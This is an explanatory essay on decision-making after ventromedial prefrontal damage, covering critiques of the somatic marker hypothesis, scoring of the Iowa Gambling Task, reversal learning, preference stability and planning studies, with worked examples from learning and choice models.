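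Damasio's theory can explain these results because it allows the brain to simulate a bodily state through the "as if" loop, and people who have lived for years with a spinal injury may have come to rely more on simulation. The brain can also receive information from the body by other routes, such as hormones and the nerves of the face. Each of these explanations is reasonable, but Dunn and colleagues observe that together they make the theory almost impossible to refute, since nobody can find patients who have lost both every bodily signal and the ability to simulate one.

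The autonomic patients are still a problem for the theory. Scans of 15 people with the disease showed a loss of tissue in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas that represent the state of the body, so we might expect their simulations to be impaired too. In 2004, Bechara proposed that people use the real body when an outcome is uncertain and the simulation when it is predictable. The outcome of a card is uncertain, especially early in the game, so his proposal implies that these patients should have had trouble.

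It is also unclear what the skin responses measure. Decks A and B lose money overall, and their results vary far more than those of C and D. A card from deck B brings either +$100 or −$1,150, with a standard deviation of $375. A card from deck D brings either +$50 or −$200, with a standard deviation of $75. People might sweat before choosing deck B because a lot of money is at stake on the next card, whatever they think of the deck.

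Tomb and colleagues tested this by changing the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Their players mostly chose the good decks, and they now sweated more before choosing them. The Iowa group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative, so the players may have been sweating in something like eager anticipation. That is possible, but then a person couldn't use the sweat alone to decide whether to take the card. Another signal would have to distinguish good from bad, and Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had not produced evidence of one.

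The responses aren't closely related to success either. Crone and colleagues gave a modified version of the game to 96 students and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players had stronger responses before the bad decks, but the moderate players learned the game without them. In a study of 40 Japanese students, Suzuki and colleagues found that players' anticipatory responses were unrelated to how often they chose the risky decks. Players who sweated more after seeing a card's result improved faster. Crone and colleagues found no such benefit in their players, so the role of these later responses is unsettled. A patient known as RMB, whose damage included part of the orbitofrontal cortex, had normal sweat and verbal responses to emotional pictures but still did badly at the game.

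Sweating is slow, so a skin response recorded just before a choice may come from a decision the player has already made. When Amiez and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys on a simpler version of the task, the animals' skin responses were associated with waiting for the reward after a decision rather than with making the decision.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the somatic marker hypothesis, which it describes as placing the bodily reaction after the brain has evaluated a reward or punishment. If that order is right, a patient who doesn't sweat before choosing deck B may lack the evaluation, and the dry palms would be a symptom of its absence. Damasio could therefore be wrong about the body's role and still right that vmPFC damage impairs evaluation. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that the theory's defenders consider none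 of these criticisms fatal and hold that other kinds of evidence support it.

### What the score measures

Researchers usually score the game as the number of cards taken from the good decks minus the number taken from the bad decks, so scores range from −100 to 100. A low score looks abnormal only if healthy people score well, but about 20% of healthy adults take more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) lists a study of 1,547 college students whose average score was about 1, meaning that on average they took about half their cards from the good decks.

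Deck B is part of the reason, because many healthy players like it, presumably because its penalties are rare. Suppose a player dislikes frequent penalties and divides his cards equally between B and D. He scores 0 and breaks even, like someone who chooses at random, although he has a clear and consistent preference. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* found short-sighted choices even among the students whose knowledge had seemed good. If such people can manage their lives, a low score is weak evidence that someone can't. But Moore and colleagues found no sign that the gap between patients and healthy players had narrowed in newer studies, so the popularity of deck B doesn't seem to have made the game useless for comparing groups.

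The task is less useful for judging one person. Moore and colleagues describe the agreement between a healthy person's scores on two occasions as low to moderate. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, somebody who scored 20 points below average the first time would be expected to score only 10 below the next time. Scores change partly because a player who has worked out the decks no longer faces the same problem. Patients with brain injuries don't improve in this way, so EVR's repeated failures are more convincing than a single bad game.

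The original game also makes it hard to separate attraction to gains from avoidance of losses, because a player who takes a card from deck D is also declining one from deck B. Haynes, Haines and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task*, used a version that offers one deck at a time, which the player can accept or refuse. Unlike the original, this version can distinguish someone who accepts everything from someone who refuses everything.

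Moore and colleagues pooled 25 studies, covering 994 people with brain injuries of any kind and 1,194 healthy people. On average, the patients scored 0.57 within-group standard deviations lower than the healthy people (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.82). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average patient below about 72% of healthy people. The groups did not differ over the first 20 cards, when nobody has learned much, but they differed clearly in every later block of 20.

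The size of the difference depended on the type of injury. It was −0.93 for strokes, tumours and other injuries not caused by a blow to the head, −0.49 for head injuries that doctors had confirmed, and −0.07, almost zero, for head injuries that were only self-reported. Many of the self-reported injuries were probably mild or had healed.

Even the overall difference may be too large. Small studies reported larger differences than big ones, which often happens when small studies that find little effect go unpublished. Correcting for this shrank the difference to −0.20, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.20, so it could be zero. Such corrections are rough when studies disagree as much as these do. Six of the studies had no healthy group, so Moore and colleagues had to use one from another study. They also left out some important lesion studies because the scores were in a different form.

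Such an analysis would ideally compare vmPFC damage with damage elsewhere, but too few studies reported the lesion site for Moore and colleagues to pool results by site. They list scores for some groups with damage in particular places, including those from studies led by Wang, Clark, Cardoso and Besnard. The last column below is calculated from those scores, using the same measure as the pooled figures. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, which people use to hold information in mind.

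| Site of damage | Study | Patients | Patients' average score | Healthy average score | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | Wang | 27 | −2.0 | 11.4 | −0.7 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Wang | 29 | 2.9 | 11.4 | −0.4 |
| Right frontal lobe | Clark | 24 | −9.1 | 23.6 | −1.5 |
| Left frontal lobe | Clark | 22 | 7.0 | 23.6 | −0.7 |
| Frontal lobe (stroke) | Cardoso | 9 | −16.4 | 23.0 | −1.9 |
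| Cerebellum (stroke) | Cardoso | 9 | 3.8 | 23.0 | −1.1 |
| Prefrontal cortex | Besnard | 15 | 36.5 | 25.5 | +0.5 |

Nine people with strokes in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain and far from the vmPFC, did worse than healthy players, while fifteen people with prefrontal damage did better. Some of the variation is due to chance because the groups are so small, but the table still gives little support to the idea that a bad score indicates vmPFC damage.

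Wang's study doesn't show a reliable difference between vmPFC and dorsolateral patients. Only the vmPFC patients scored significantly below the healthy group, but the two patient groups were only about five points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of that size. The healthy players were also much younger, averaging 21 years old against about 49 for the patients. A smaller study by Xi and colleagues found a clearer difference between the two lesion sites. Over the last 20 cards, its 16 vmPFC patients still took about two more bad cards than good ones, while its 14 dorsolateral patients took two or three more good cards than bad.

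The Iowa group had found in its own laboratory that 35 patients with damage to the outer temporal lobe or the occipital lobe played normally. By 2005, however, Bechara and colleagues agreed that dorsolateral damage impairs play too. They attributed this to poor working memory, since a player has to keep track of four decks at once. A vmPFC patient with the same score might remember every penalty but have a different problem, such as being unable to give up a deck that used to pay. Consistent with this, Maia and McClelland mention that vmPFC patients played about as well as healthy people when Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start.

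## Which part of evaluation does the damage impair?

A player who starts with deck B first learns to like it and then has to unlearn the preference. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, suspected that patients with vmPFC damage fail at the unlearning. They tested these patients, patients with dorsolateral damage and healthy people on the usual game and on a version with the decks reordered so that the losses came early. If deck B's penalty comes on the first card, for example, the player is $1,150 down at once and still $250 down after ten cards, so he never has a reason to like the deck.

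Patients with vmPFC damage and patients with dorsolateral damage both did badly at the usual card game. *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) recounts that the vmPFC patients played as well as healthy people when the bad decks had no early advantage. Trouble unlearning an early preference for those decks did not explain the dorsolateral patients' poor play, so the two groups seem to have failed for different reasons.

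The result suggests that vmPFC patients can weigh a rare large loss against many small wins and act on the answer. People with flat or very noisy scores for the decks would have trouble whatever the order of the cards. The patients look more like people with an out-of-date evaluator, which is a kind of bias. They may not have done quite as well as healthy people, though. Messimeris and colleagues note that studies of vmPFC damage typically have about ten patients or fewer, and a moderate deficit is easy to miss in a group of that size.

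Simpler tests of reversal learning support the same conclusion. These typically show two pictures, only one of which is rewarded, and later switch which one it is. Messimeris and colleagues cite four studies in which vmPFC patients had trouble with the switch and one in which they did not. These patients usually learn the original preference normally if the correct picture is rewarded every time. Fellows adds that patients who do worse at reversal also tend to cope worse in everyday life.

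The Iowa group did not accept that trouble with reversal explained the gambling results. Bechara and colleagues replied that their patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, just as healthy people do, but go back to it sooner and more often. They also pointed out that many vmPFC patients, including EVR, excel at the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also involves a rule change. In their experience, trouble with reversal occurs mainly when the damage reaches the back of the orbitofrontal cortex. They also argued that reversal needs a "stop" signal, which they took to be a somatic marker.

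The last of these arguments defends the theory but doesn't distinguish it from its rival, since anyone who thinks the patients fail to update a preference can agree that some signal is missing. The card-sorting argument is also weaker than it looks, because in that test the examiner tells the person after each card whether it was right, and no deck has become attractive by paying out money. But patients leave and come back, which is hard to explain if they simply get stuck.

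### Giving too much weight to the latest card

Bechara and colleagues thought the patients went back because the most recent result counted for too much. A standard learning rule shows how this could work. After each card, the player adjusts his estimate *Q* of a deck's worth:

*Q* ← *Q* + *a*(*r* − *Q*),

where *r* is what the card brought and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With *a* = 0.05 the estimate moves a twentieth of the way toward the latest result, so it averages over many cards. With *a* = 0.5 it moves halfway each time, and a card five turns back hardly matters.

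Suppose two players take cards from each deck in rotation, and decks B and D each produce their one penalty in every ten cards. After many rounds their estimates settle into a repeating cycle:

| | Slow learner (*a* = 0.05): deck B | Deck D | Fast learner (*a* = 0.5): deck B | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the penalty | −$56 | $19 | −$526 | −$75 |
| After 1 win | −$48 | $20 | −$213 | −$13 |
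| After 2 wins | −$41 | $22 | −$56 | $19 |
| After 3 wins | −$34 | $23 | $22 | $34 |
| After 4 wins | −$27 | $25 | $61 | $42 |
| After 9 wins | $2 | $30 | $99 | $50 |

Once both learners have enough experience with the decks, the slow learner always thinks deck D is better. The fast learner turns against deck B after a penalty, but prefers it again from the fourth win onward, until the next penalty. Before the first penalty, deck B looks better at any learning rate because its wins are larger.

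The example assumes that players keep drawing from deck B. A real player with an estimate of −$526 would avoid it, and under this rule the estimate for a deck he avoids never changes. The rule therefore can't explain why patients return to the deck unless something is added, such as curiosity or forgetting. In several later models, the estimate for a deck fades while the player draws from others. If it halves with each card drawn elsewhere, −$526 shrinks to about −$16 after five cards.

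Hochman, Yechiam and Bechara (2010), in *Recency gets larger as lesions move from anterior to posterior locations*, estimated the learning rate for 14 Iowa patients with prefrontal damage. They used the expectancy-valence model, which combines the rule above with two other quantities. One is the weight *w* that a player gives to wins compared with losses, so that a card feels like

*r* = *w* × win − (1 − *w*) × loss.

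The other parameter measures how consistently a patient's choices follow his estimates. A patient who was drawn to wins, one who forgot old losses and one who chose erratically could all get the same score on the game, and the model is meant to tell them apart.

The more damage a patient had at the back of the vmPFC, the higher his learning rate. The correlation was 0.77 for the right side of the brain and 0.59 for the left. For the front of the vmPFC, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.41, neither statistically reliable. The extent of the damage did not reliably correlate with how patients weighted wins and losses or with their consistency. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the back of the region matters more because it connects directly to structures involved in emotion, so damage there also cuts off the front.

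Fourteen patients are too few to establish a difference between front and back. The study also found a correlation of 0.61 for the left outer part of the orbitofrontal region, near the back, where the patients had lost less than 5% of the tissue on average. Such slight damage seems unlikely to have had such a large effect. Because there was no healthy group, the study can relate learning rate to damage but can't show that the patients' rates were abnormal.

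The model may be part of the problem. In *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024) examined which choice patterns six models of the game can produce. They simulated a full game at each of 777.6 million combinations of settings for two newer models. Many real players prefer the decks with rare penalties, B and D. The expectancy-valence model strongly produces this pattern in only 7.5% of its settings, while the newer Value plus Sequential Exploration model produces it in 47%.

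The newer model also fitted best across 45 datasets with 1,428 participants, 40 of them simulated. None of the groups described had brain lesions, so we don't know that it would fit best for vmPFC patients. Still, the comparison is a reason to distrust the earlier estimates. If a patient likes deck B because its penalties are rare, and the earlier model has few ways to represent that, it may estimate a high learning rate for him instead, since a fast learner also likes deck B between penalties. The newer model includes a bonus for decks the player has not tried lately, so it could also attribute an early return to a deck to exploration.

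Recency also conflicts with the evidence on reversal, which is a more basic problem. A person who gives too much weight to the latest result should be good at reversal, because he forgets his old preference quickly. Suppose he values one picture at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and the better one stops being rewarded. His estimate of it falls below 0.2 after three failures if *a* = 0.5, but only after fourteen if *a* = 0.1. Patients who are slow to reverse therefore look like slow learners. Reordering the cards wouldn't cure a fast learner either, because he would still prefer deck B from the fourth win after its penalty.

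Perhaps some patients have one problem and some the other, depending on where the lesion is. The patients' estimates may also change quickly while their habits of choosing do not. Neither account explains all the results by itself.

### Enjoying a reward and knowing what it is now worth

Messimeris and colleagues found little support for the idea that patients with vmPFC damage choose badly because they no longer enjoy rewards. In one study, these patients reported less happiness than patients with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex. But in a larger group of combat veterans with penetrating brain injuries, damage to the vmPFC on both sides was not associated with a loss of pleasure in questionnaires or clinical interviews. Patients who won money in a gambling task rated the win as pleasant and had normal bodily responses to it. In the terms used for learning agents, the damage seems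 to spare the response to reward and impair the estimate of future rewards.

A lack of regret probably doesn't explain the choices of patients whose damage is confined to the vmPFC. In a study that Fellows reviewed in 2007, vmPFC patients were disappointed when a gamble lost but weren't bothered to learn that the gamble they had turned down would have won. Someone who doesn't feel that regret could miss the lesson that another option was better. However, Messimeris and colleagues report that later work traced the lack of regret to damage further from the midline, on the lower surface of the frontal lobes.

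The value of a reward can change without any change in the world, for instance when a person has eaten too much of it. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* describes an experiment in which patients learned which action brought which food, then ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it. It would then make sense to choose the action that brought the other food. Patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing the action for the food they had just eaten, even though they had learned the task normally and gave normal ratings when asked how pleasant that food now was.

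This failure is narrower than being unable to judge what something is worth, because the patients could judge the food but their judgement didn't affect what they did. An agent that scores predicted outcomes at the moment of choice changes its choice as soon as the food's score changes, whereas an agent that stores a single number for each action keeps the old number until it tries the action again and gets a worse outcome than that number predicted. The patients behaved like the second kind of agent, but it's hard to tell from the study why. They may have been unable to connect the food's new worth with the action. Or they may have failed at prediction by not thinking of the food when they chose, since a person can learn a habit that produces food without picturing the food each time.

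Updating can also go wrong when a person attributes an outcome to the wrong choice. Suppose a player takes a card from C, then one from D, then loses $1,150 on B. If he blames all three decks, he will lower his estimates of C and D, the good ones. In 2017, MaryAnn Noonan and colleagues gave patients a learning task with three options and found this error after damage to the outer orbitofrontal cortex. Patients with vmPFC damage credited outcomes much more normally, but they chose more erratically when a valuable but irrelevant alternative was present. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that vmPFC damage impairs learning the value of objects, such as pictures, but not of actions, such as moving a joystick one way or the other. Learning about actions depends on a region higher on the inner wall of the frontal lobes.

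### Preferences that change from one occasion to the next

All the tests so far require learning, so a patient could fail them because he learns poorly and still know what he likes. Henri-Bhargava (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, points out that choosing between chocolate and vanilla involves no risk or learning, only a comparison of how much each appeals at that moment. Fellows and Farah had tested such choices in 2007 with pairs of foods, colours and famous people. Their patients with vmPFC damage, but not those with other frontal damage, contradicted themselves more often, for example by choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A.

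In 2011, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues applied a stricter test from economics to choices between real foods (*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*). For example, a person might take two chocolate bars and one juice when she could have had one bar and three juices, then later take one bar and three juices when she could have had two bars and two juices. If she likes both foods, these choices can't both maximize the same thing, because the second gives up a bundle better than the two bars and one juice she had preferred earlier. According to the summary of the evidence in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, patients with damage in this area make such inconsistent choices more often than healthy people.

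These experiments left it unclear whether the patients' preferences were circular or merely unstable. If the man choosing among three restaurants reliably prefers Thai to the bistro, the bistro to pizza and pizza to Thai, he has no ranking. If he has a ranking but it shifts from day to day, he may produce the same circle by accident. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* distinguished the two possibilities by repeating each choice. Thirteen vmPFC patients, ten patients with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. Each category had five items, and everyone faced each of the ten possible pairs 15 times.

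If each choice follows some ranking, even one that varies, the proportions of choices must satisfy

*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1

for every three items. A man with reliably circular preferences would have 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Only 5% of all possible sets of ten proportions satisfy every such condition. None of the 39 tests on vmPFC patients gave a reliable violation, compared with one of 30 for the other frontal patients and five of 60 for the healthy people.

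Passing this test doesn't show that a person has strong preferences. Someone who tossed a coin every time would get 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pass easily. Among the patients, one chose a favourite artwork over each of the two least favoured in all 15 repeats, and another never chose one artwork over another more than 73% of the time.

Flat and noisy evaluators can produce exactly the same choices, but at different speeds. The study used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence moves a point toward one of two finishing lines, and the person chooses when it reaches one. A stronger preference moves the point faster, and random jolts push it back and forth. With flat scores, the point moves slowly and the person takes longer to choose. With larger jolts, the person chooses quickly but the point often reaches the wrong line. The patients had larger jolts, at 0.12 compared with 0.09 for healthy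 people and 0.07 for other frontal patients, but their preferences moved the point about as fast as anyone's. When the patients chose an item they usually ranked lower, they took 4.8 seconds on average, while healthy people took 6.4.

That favours a noisy evaluator over a flat one, but not conclusively. The model determines only the ratio of the jolts' size to the distance between the lines. Jolts of 0.12 give the same choices and times as jolts of 0.09 with the point's speed and its distance to the lines each reduced by a quarter. So the patients may instead have had somewhat flatter scores and needed a smaller lead before choosing. Either way, they were not slow like EVR. Fellows suggests that a weakened ability to compare values might make one patient choose capriciously and another lose interest in choosing.

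It is also uncertain how specific the problem is to vmPFC damage. On a separate set of pairs that everyone saw once, 9.9% of the vmPFC patients' choices were circular, compared with 9.1% for patients with other frontal damage and 5.7% for healthy people. Only the larger jolts set the vmPFC patients apart. These effects are modest, so the vmPFC can't be the only part of the brain that ranks options. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain whose activity also varies with the value of rewards, may also help rank them.

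### Delay, risk and combinations

If noise is the main problem, it may explain why studies of impatience disagree. Messimeris and colleagues list some studies in which vmPFC patients were more inclined than healthy people to take a small sum now over a larger one later, and others in which they were not. Suppose healthy people wait for the larger sum 80% of the time. Patients with the same preference but twice the noise will wait only 67% of the time and look impatient. If the terms are worse and healthy people wait only 20% of the time, the same patients will wait 33% of the time and look patient. An experimenter can avoid mistaking noise for a difference in patience by varying the sums and delays enough to measure both the preference and the noise.

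The noise explanation fits the findings on risk less well. When offered a sure $10 or a one-in-four chance of $100, many people take the $10, although the gamble is worth $25 on average. Several studies found patients with vmPFC damage more willing to gamble, and in some of those experiments they made more money as a result. Noise could explain this by pulling choices toward an even split between the two options. But people usually avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it to escape a loss, so noise should make patients bolder about gains and more cautious about losses. In one study in the review by Messimeris and colleagues, patients instead took fewer risks with gains and more with losses.

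In some situations the damage may even remove a bias. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* describes a patient with damage on both sides who did better than healthy people at a betting task. He bet more, but this did not fully explain his success, and the study suggests that he was less subject to biases that lead healthy people to bet badly. This is only one patient, and he did not show a weaker bias from recent choices, as patients with damage on one side did. Still, the case suggests that healthy people's evaluation is not accurate in every respect.

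Most real options have several features, and patients might have trouble adding them up. When people judged artworks, vmPFC patients gave different weights to features such as the emotion a picture conveyed. When people chose between houses, they did not. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that the damage matters when the worth of an option depends on how its features combine. If *x* and *y* are two features, its worth might be

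*V* = *px* + *qy* + *kxy*,

where *p* and *q* are the weights of the separate features and *k* is the effect of having both. Suppose a man likes fish (3 points) and likes red wine (3 points) but dislikes them together (*k* = −5). The meal is worth 1 to him. If he loses the last term he will score it at 6, and he will do so every time, so his evaluator is biased rather than noisy. He will judge correctly whenever the features don't affect each other, which may be the case for many features of a house. This is a promising way to reconcile the results, but so far it rests mainly on one study.

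### Losing track of what has changed

The evidence on reversal came from both people and animals, which made it look especially strong. Fellows could point to experiments in which rats and monkeys with orbitofrontal damage persisted with a choice that no longer brought a reward. However, surgeons had made many of the older monkey lesions by suction, which also cuts nerve fibres passing through to other areas. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues instead injected macaques with a toxin that kills the cells of the orbitofrontal cortex but spares those fibres. These monkeys learned reversals normally but, like the human patients, failed to change their choices after eating their fill of a food.

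Strokes and tumours destroy both cells and fibres, so a patient's trouble with reversal may come from a cut connection. If so, the failure to use a food's new value is better evidence of what the area itself does. The animal results are mixed, since marmosets and rats do have trouble with reversal after lesions that spare fibres, but the tasks and exact areas also differed.

Even a real reversal deficit may not be a deficit of evaluation. Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the orbitofrontal cortex tracks a person's current situation, including the parts he can't see. In a reversal task, the unseen part is which picture is currently rewarded. Messimeris and colleagues call this the "cognitive map" hypothesis and list it among the rivals to the idea that the vmPFC assigns value.

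Suppose the good picture pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the experimenter occasionally swaps them. A man who knows this is 90% sure that picture A is the good one. He chooses it and wins nothing, which happens 20% of the time with a good picture and 80% with a bad one. His confidence falls to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

After a second failure it is 36%, and he changes to B. He already knew what to do if the pictures had been swapped, so he hasn't had to unlearn anything. Someone who can't represent the swap has only his estimate of each picture, and with a learning rate of 0.1 he may need fourteen failures to change, as calculated earlier.

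On this account, a patient who fails at reversal has misjudged his situation rather than the value of his options. The fault would then lie in plan generation, because he has to know his situation to predict what an action will lead to. This fits the finding that patients usually learn a first preference well, and also their success with the reordered decks, where they have no apparent change to detect. It doesn't explain why they waver between two chocolate bars. It also doesn't fit the macaque results, because animals that had lost track of the situation should have been slow to reverse, and the macaques were not.

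Researchers could test the account by telling patients when the pictures have been swapped. Patients who had only missed the change should then choose correctly, unlike those whose preference was stuck. The three patients who understood the decks in the 1997 gambling experiment already had that kind of information, but it didn't help them.

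## Is planning intact in these patients?

The main evidence that planning survives vmPFC damage comes from the spoken tests that Saver and Damasio gave EVR. But one of the test problems, a quarrel over a television channel, needs only a step or two of foresight. Other researchers have tested groups of patients on memory tasks, puzzles, errands and a board game, and on several of these the patients planned less well than EVR seemed to.

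### Remembering, planning and gambling

The best-known evidence for a separation comes from tests of working memory. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1998), in *Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, gave the Iowa Gambling Task and delay tasks to nine patients with vmPFC damage, ten with damage higher in the frontal lobes and 21 healthy people. Delay tasks test working memory by making a person wait before using information they have been given. Four patients whose vmPFC damage lay toward the front did badly only at the gambling task, while patients with damage higher up on the right side did badly only at the delay tasks. This is a double dissociation, although the other five vmPFC patients, whose damage lay further back, did badly at both.

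A planner needs working memory to keep the first step in mind while thinking about the second. But a person can have an excellent memory and never think ahead, so the experiment separates choosing from remembering without testing planning. Half of the double dissociation is also weaker than it first seemed, because the Iowa group came to accept that poor memory can impair performance on the gambling task. *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task* describes the group's position as asymmetric, since people with sound memory can also do badly on the task. The gambling task may therefore just be more demanding than the memory task.

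*Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002) tested planning, memory and the ability to shift attention. It also compared four groups of patients with healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task and two newer decision tasks. Patients with small orbitofrontal lesions planned normally, but they also made normal decisions on all three tasks. Patients with dorsolateral damage and patients with damage to the upper inner part of the frontal lobes did badly at both planning and the gambling task. Patients with large frontal lesions had many kinds of problems and were the only ones who took unusual risks.

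Where planning was normal, choices were normal too, and the two groups with smaller lesions who gambled badly also planned badly. These results don't fit well with the idea that such patients plan soundly but choose badly. The orbitofrontal patients did show some sign of deliberating for too long, as EVR did when choosing a restaurant.

The study suggests that its patients may have differed from the Iowa group's in lesion size, the side of the brain affected and psychiatric symptoms. Size could matter a good deal, since a large lesion may damage areas needed for planning as well as those needed for evaluation. The exact position could matter too. Schneider and Koenigs note that the lesions in vmPFC studies usually include both the surface above the eyes and the inner wall of the frontal lobes. A small lesion on the surface alone might leave enough of the inner wall for normal decisions.

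### Errands, puzzles and imagined futures

Several studies found that patients had trouble with planning itself. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Shallice and Burgess (1991) and by Tranel and colleagues (2007) in which patients planned and carried out a series of real errands, and did it badly. Errands are much closer to daily life than a spoken test, but the results are harder to interpret. A patient who comes home without stamps may have forgotten them, gone to the shops in a foolish order, or spent the whole afternoon on one errand because it seemed more important than it was.

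The location of the damage is also uncertain here. Chau, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, point out that patients with damage to the frontal pole, the front tip of the frontal lobes, often do well on standard tests but have trouble in real or simulated situations. If a patient's lesion extends that far forward, his trouble with errands may have little to do with the vmPFC.

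Holton and colleagues also cite a 1990 study by Owen and colleagues that used the Tower of London, a puzzle in which a person moves coloured balls between pegs until they match a given arrangement. The goal is fixed, so the player doesn't have to decide what it is worth. But the puzzle can still reveal a fault in evaluation, because he needs some sense of whether a move brings him closer to the goal. For example, he sometimes has to move a ball out of its final position to let another one past, and a player who judged positions by counting the balls already in place would reject that move.

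In 2005 Fellows and Farah found that vmPFC patients had trouble imagining events in the distant future, although they did not discount future rewards unusually steeply. Bertossi, Ciaramelli and colleagues later found that such patients described imagined future events in less detail, and had similar difficulty with fictitious experiences and memories of their own past. A faulty evaluator doesn't easily explain this, because describing a scene doesn't require judging its worth. The patients seem to have trouble constructing the scene.

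A patient who describes the future sparsely may still plan well. The man at the pizzeria can know that he will have heartburn without picturing himself awake at three in the morning. But if a vague picture moves him less than a vivid one, he will give the heartburn too little weight, and an observer will conclude that his evaluation has failed when the problem began with how he imagined the outcome.

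Patients may also think about the future less often when nobody prompts them. PsyPost's *Brain damage reveals how a specific region generates mind wandering* describes a study in which Ciaramelli and colleagues found less mind-wandering after vmPFC damage, and suggests that this could limit planning in daily life. If so, a patient might plan well in a clinic, where an examiner keeps asking what could happen next, but rarely plan at home. Participants in the study classified their own thoughts when a computer interrupted them, so some of the difference could come from how well patients notice what they are thinking.

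### A board game that separates search from scoring

None of these tests measures plan generation and plan evaluation separately in the same decisions. Holton and colleagues tried to do that with Four-in-a-Row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four of their pieces in a line wins. The board allows about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to work through.

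Ten patients with vmPFC damage, eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against computer opponents. The opponents became stronger after a player won twice and weaker after a loss. The researchers then fitted a model to each person's moves. The model has one part that scores positions and another that searches through possible moves. If black is about to move, a position is worth

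*V* = centre + *C* × (sum of *wᵢfᵢ* for black) − (sum of *wᵢfᵢ* for white) + noise.

Here *fᵢ* is the number of times pattern *i* appears, and *wᵢ* is the weight a player gives to that pattern. A pattern might be two pieces with room to become four, or three pieces with the remaining square empty. "Centre" adds value for pieces near the middle of the board. *C* adjusts for whose turn it is, because a pattern is more useful to the player about to move.

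An example with invented weights shows how the formula works. A pair has a weight of 1, a three has a weight of 5, *C* is 1.5, and the centre and the noise are ignored. Black has two pairs and white has a three, so the position is worth 1.5 × 2 − 5 = −2 to black, who should block. If black overlooks white's three, the position seems to be worth +3, and white wins on the next move.

The search works like this:

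1. The model scores every legal move from the current position.
2. It drops any move that scores too far below the best one.
3. It follows the most promising line that remains, assuming that both players choose what is best for them, and scores every legal move at the end of that line.
4. It uses the new scores to revise its view of the earlier moves, then either stops or goes back to step 2. The chance of stopping is the same each time.

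Holton and colleagues calculated three measures for each person from the fitted model. Planning depth is the average length of the model's best line of play across 5,482 positions from games between people. Heuristic quality is the correlation between the scores that a person's weights give those positions and the scores that an ideal player would give them. The feature drop rate is the probability that a player overlooks a pattern, which the model represents by setting the pattern's weight to zero for that move.

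The patients with vmPFC damage played worse than both other groups. Holton and colleagues measured playing strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the differences between ratings matter. The median rating was −66 for vmPFC patients, 33.5 for the other patients and 27.5 for healthy people. On the usual scale, a player rated 100 higher than their opponent is expected to score about 64% of the points in a match.

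The percentages below come from the study's test statistics. They show how often the vmPFC patient did worse when every vmPFC patient is paired with every person in the comparison group. If the groups were alike, the figure would be about 50%. The *p*-value is the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the groups were the same.

| | Worse than patients with other damage | *p* | Worse than healthy people | *p* |
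|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | 83% of pairs | 0.021 | 76% of pairs | 0.014 |
| Overlooked features | 90% | 0.002 | 82% | 0.001 |
| Planning depth | 81% | 0.013 | 66% | 0.073 |
| Heuristic quality | 71% | 0.072 | 65% | 0.078 |

Holton and colleagues conclude that vmPFC damage makes people overlook relevant features and plan less far ahead, but does not significantly impair the heuristics they use to judge positions. Taken at face value, this nearly reverses the usual account of these patients, because it implies that they know what a good position looks like but don't search far or carefully enough.

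The evidence for overlooked features is fairly strong, but the evidence for a contrast between depth and heuristic quality is weak. In the comparison with healthy people, the two results are almost the same, at 66% and 65% of pairs, and neither is significant. Even if vmPFC damage lowers heuristic quality by as much as the table suggests, a comparison of ten patients with eight would miss the effect about half the time. The tests in the last three rows also count only differences in the expected direction. Testing for differences in either direction would roughly double their *p*-values.

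The depth result holds when the researchers combine both comparison groups (*p* = 0.035), but the combined group includes the eight patients who made the difference look large. A better reason to trust the comparison with those eight is that both groups of patients played with a researcher on the telephone and had similar levels of education. The healthy people came from a recruitment website, played without a researcher on the line and had generally spent longer in education. After Holton and colleagues adjusted for age and education, the difference in depth between these patients and the other patients became clearer (*p* = 0.001), and the difference from healthy people became less clear (*p* = 0.127).

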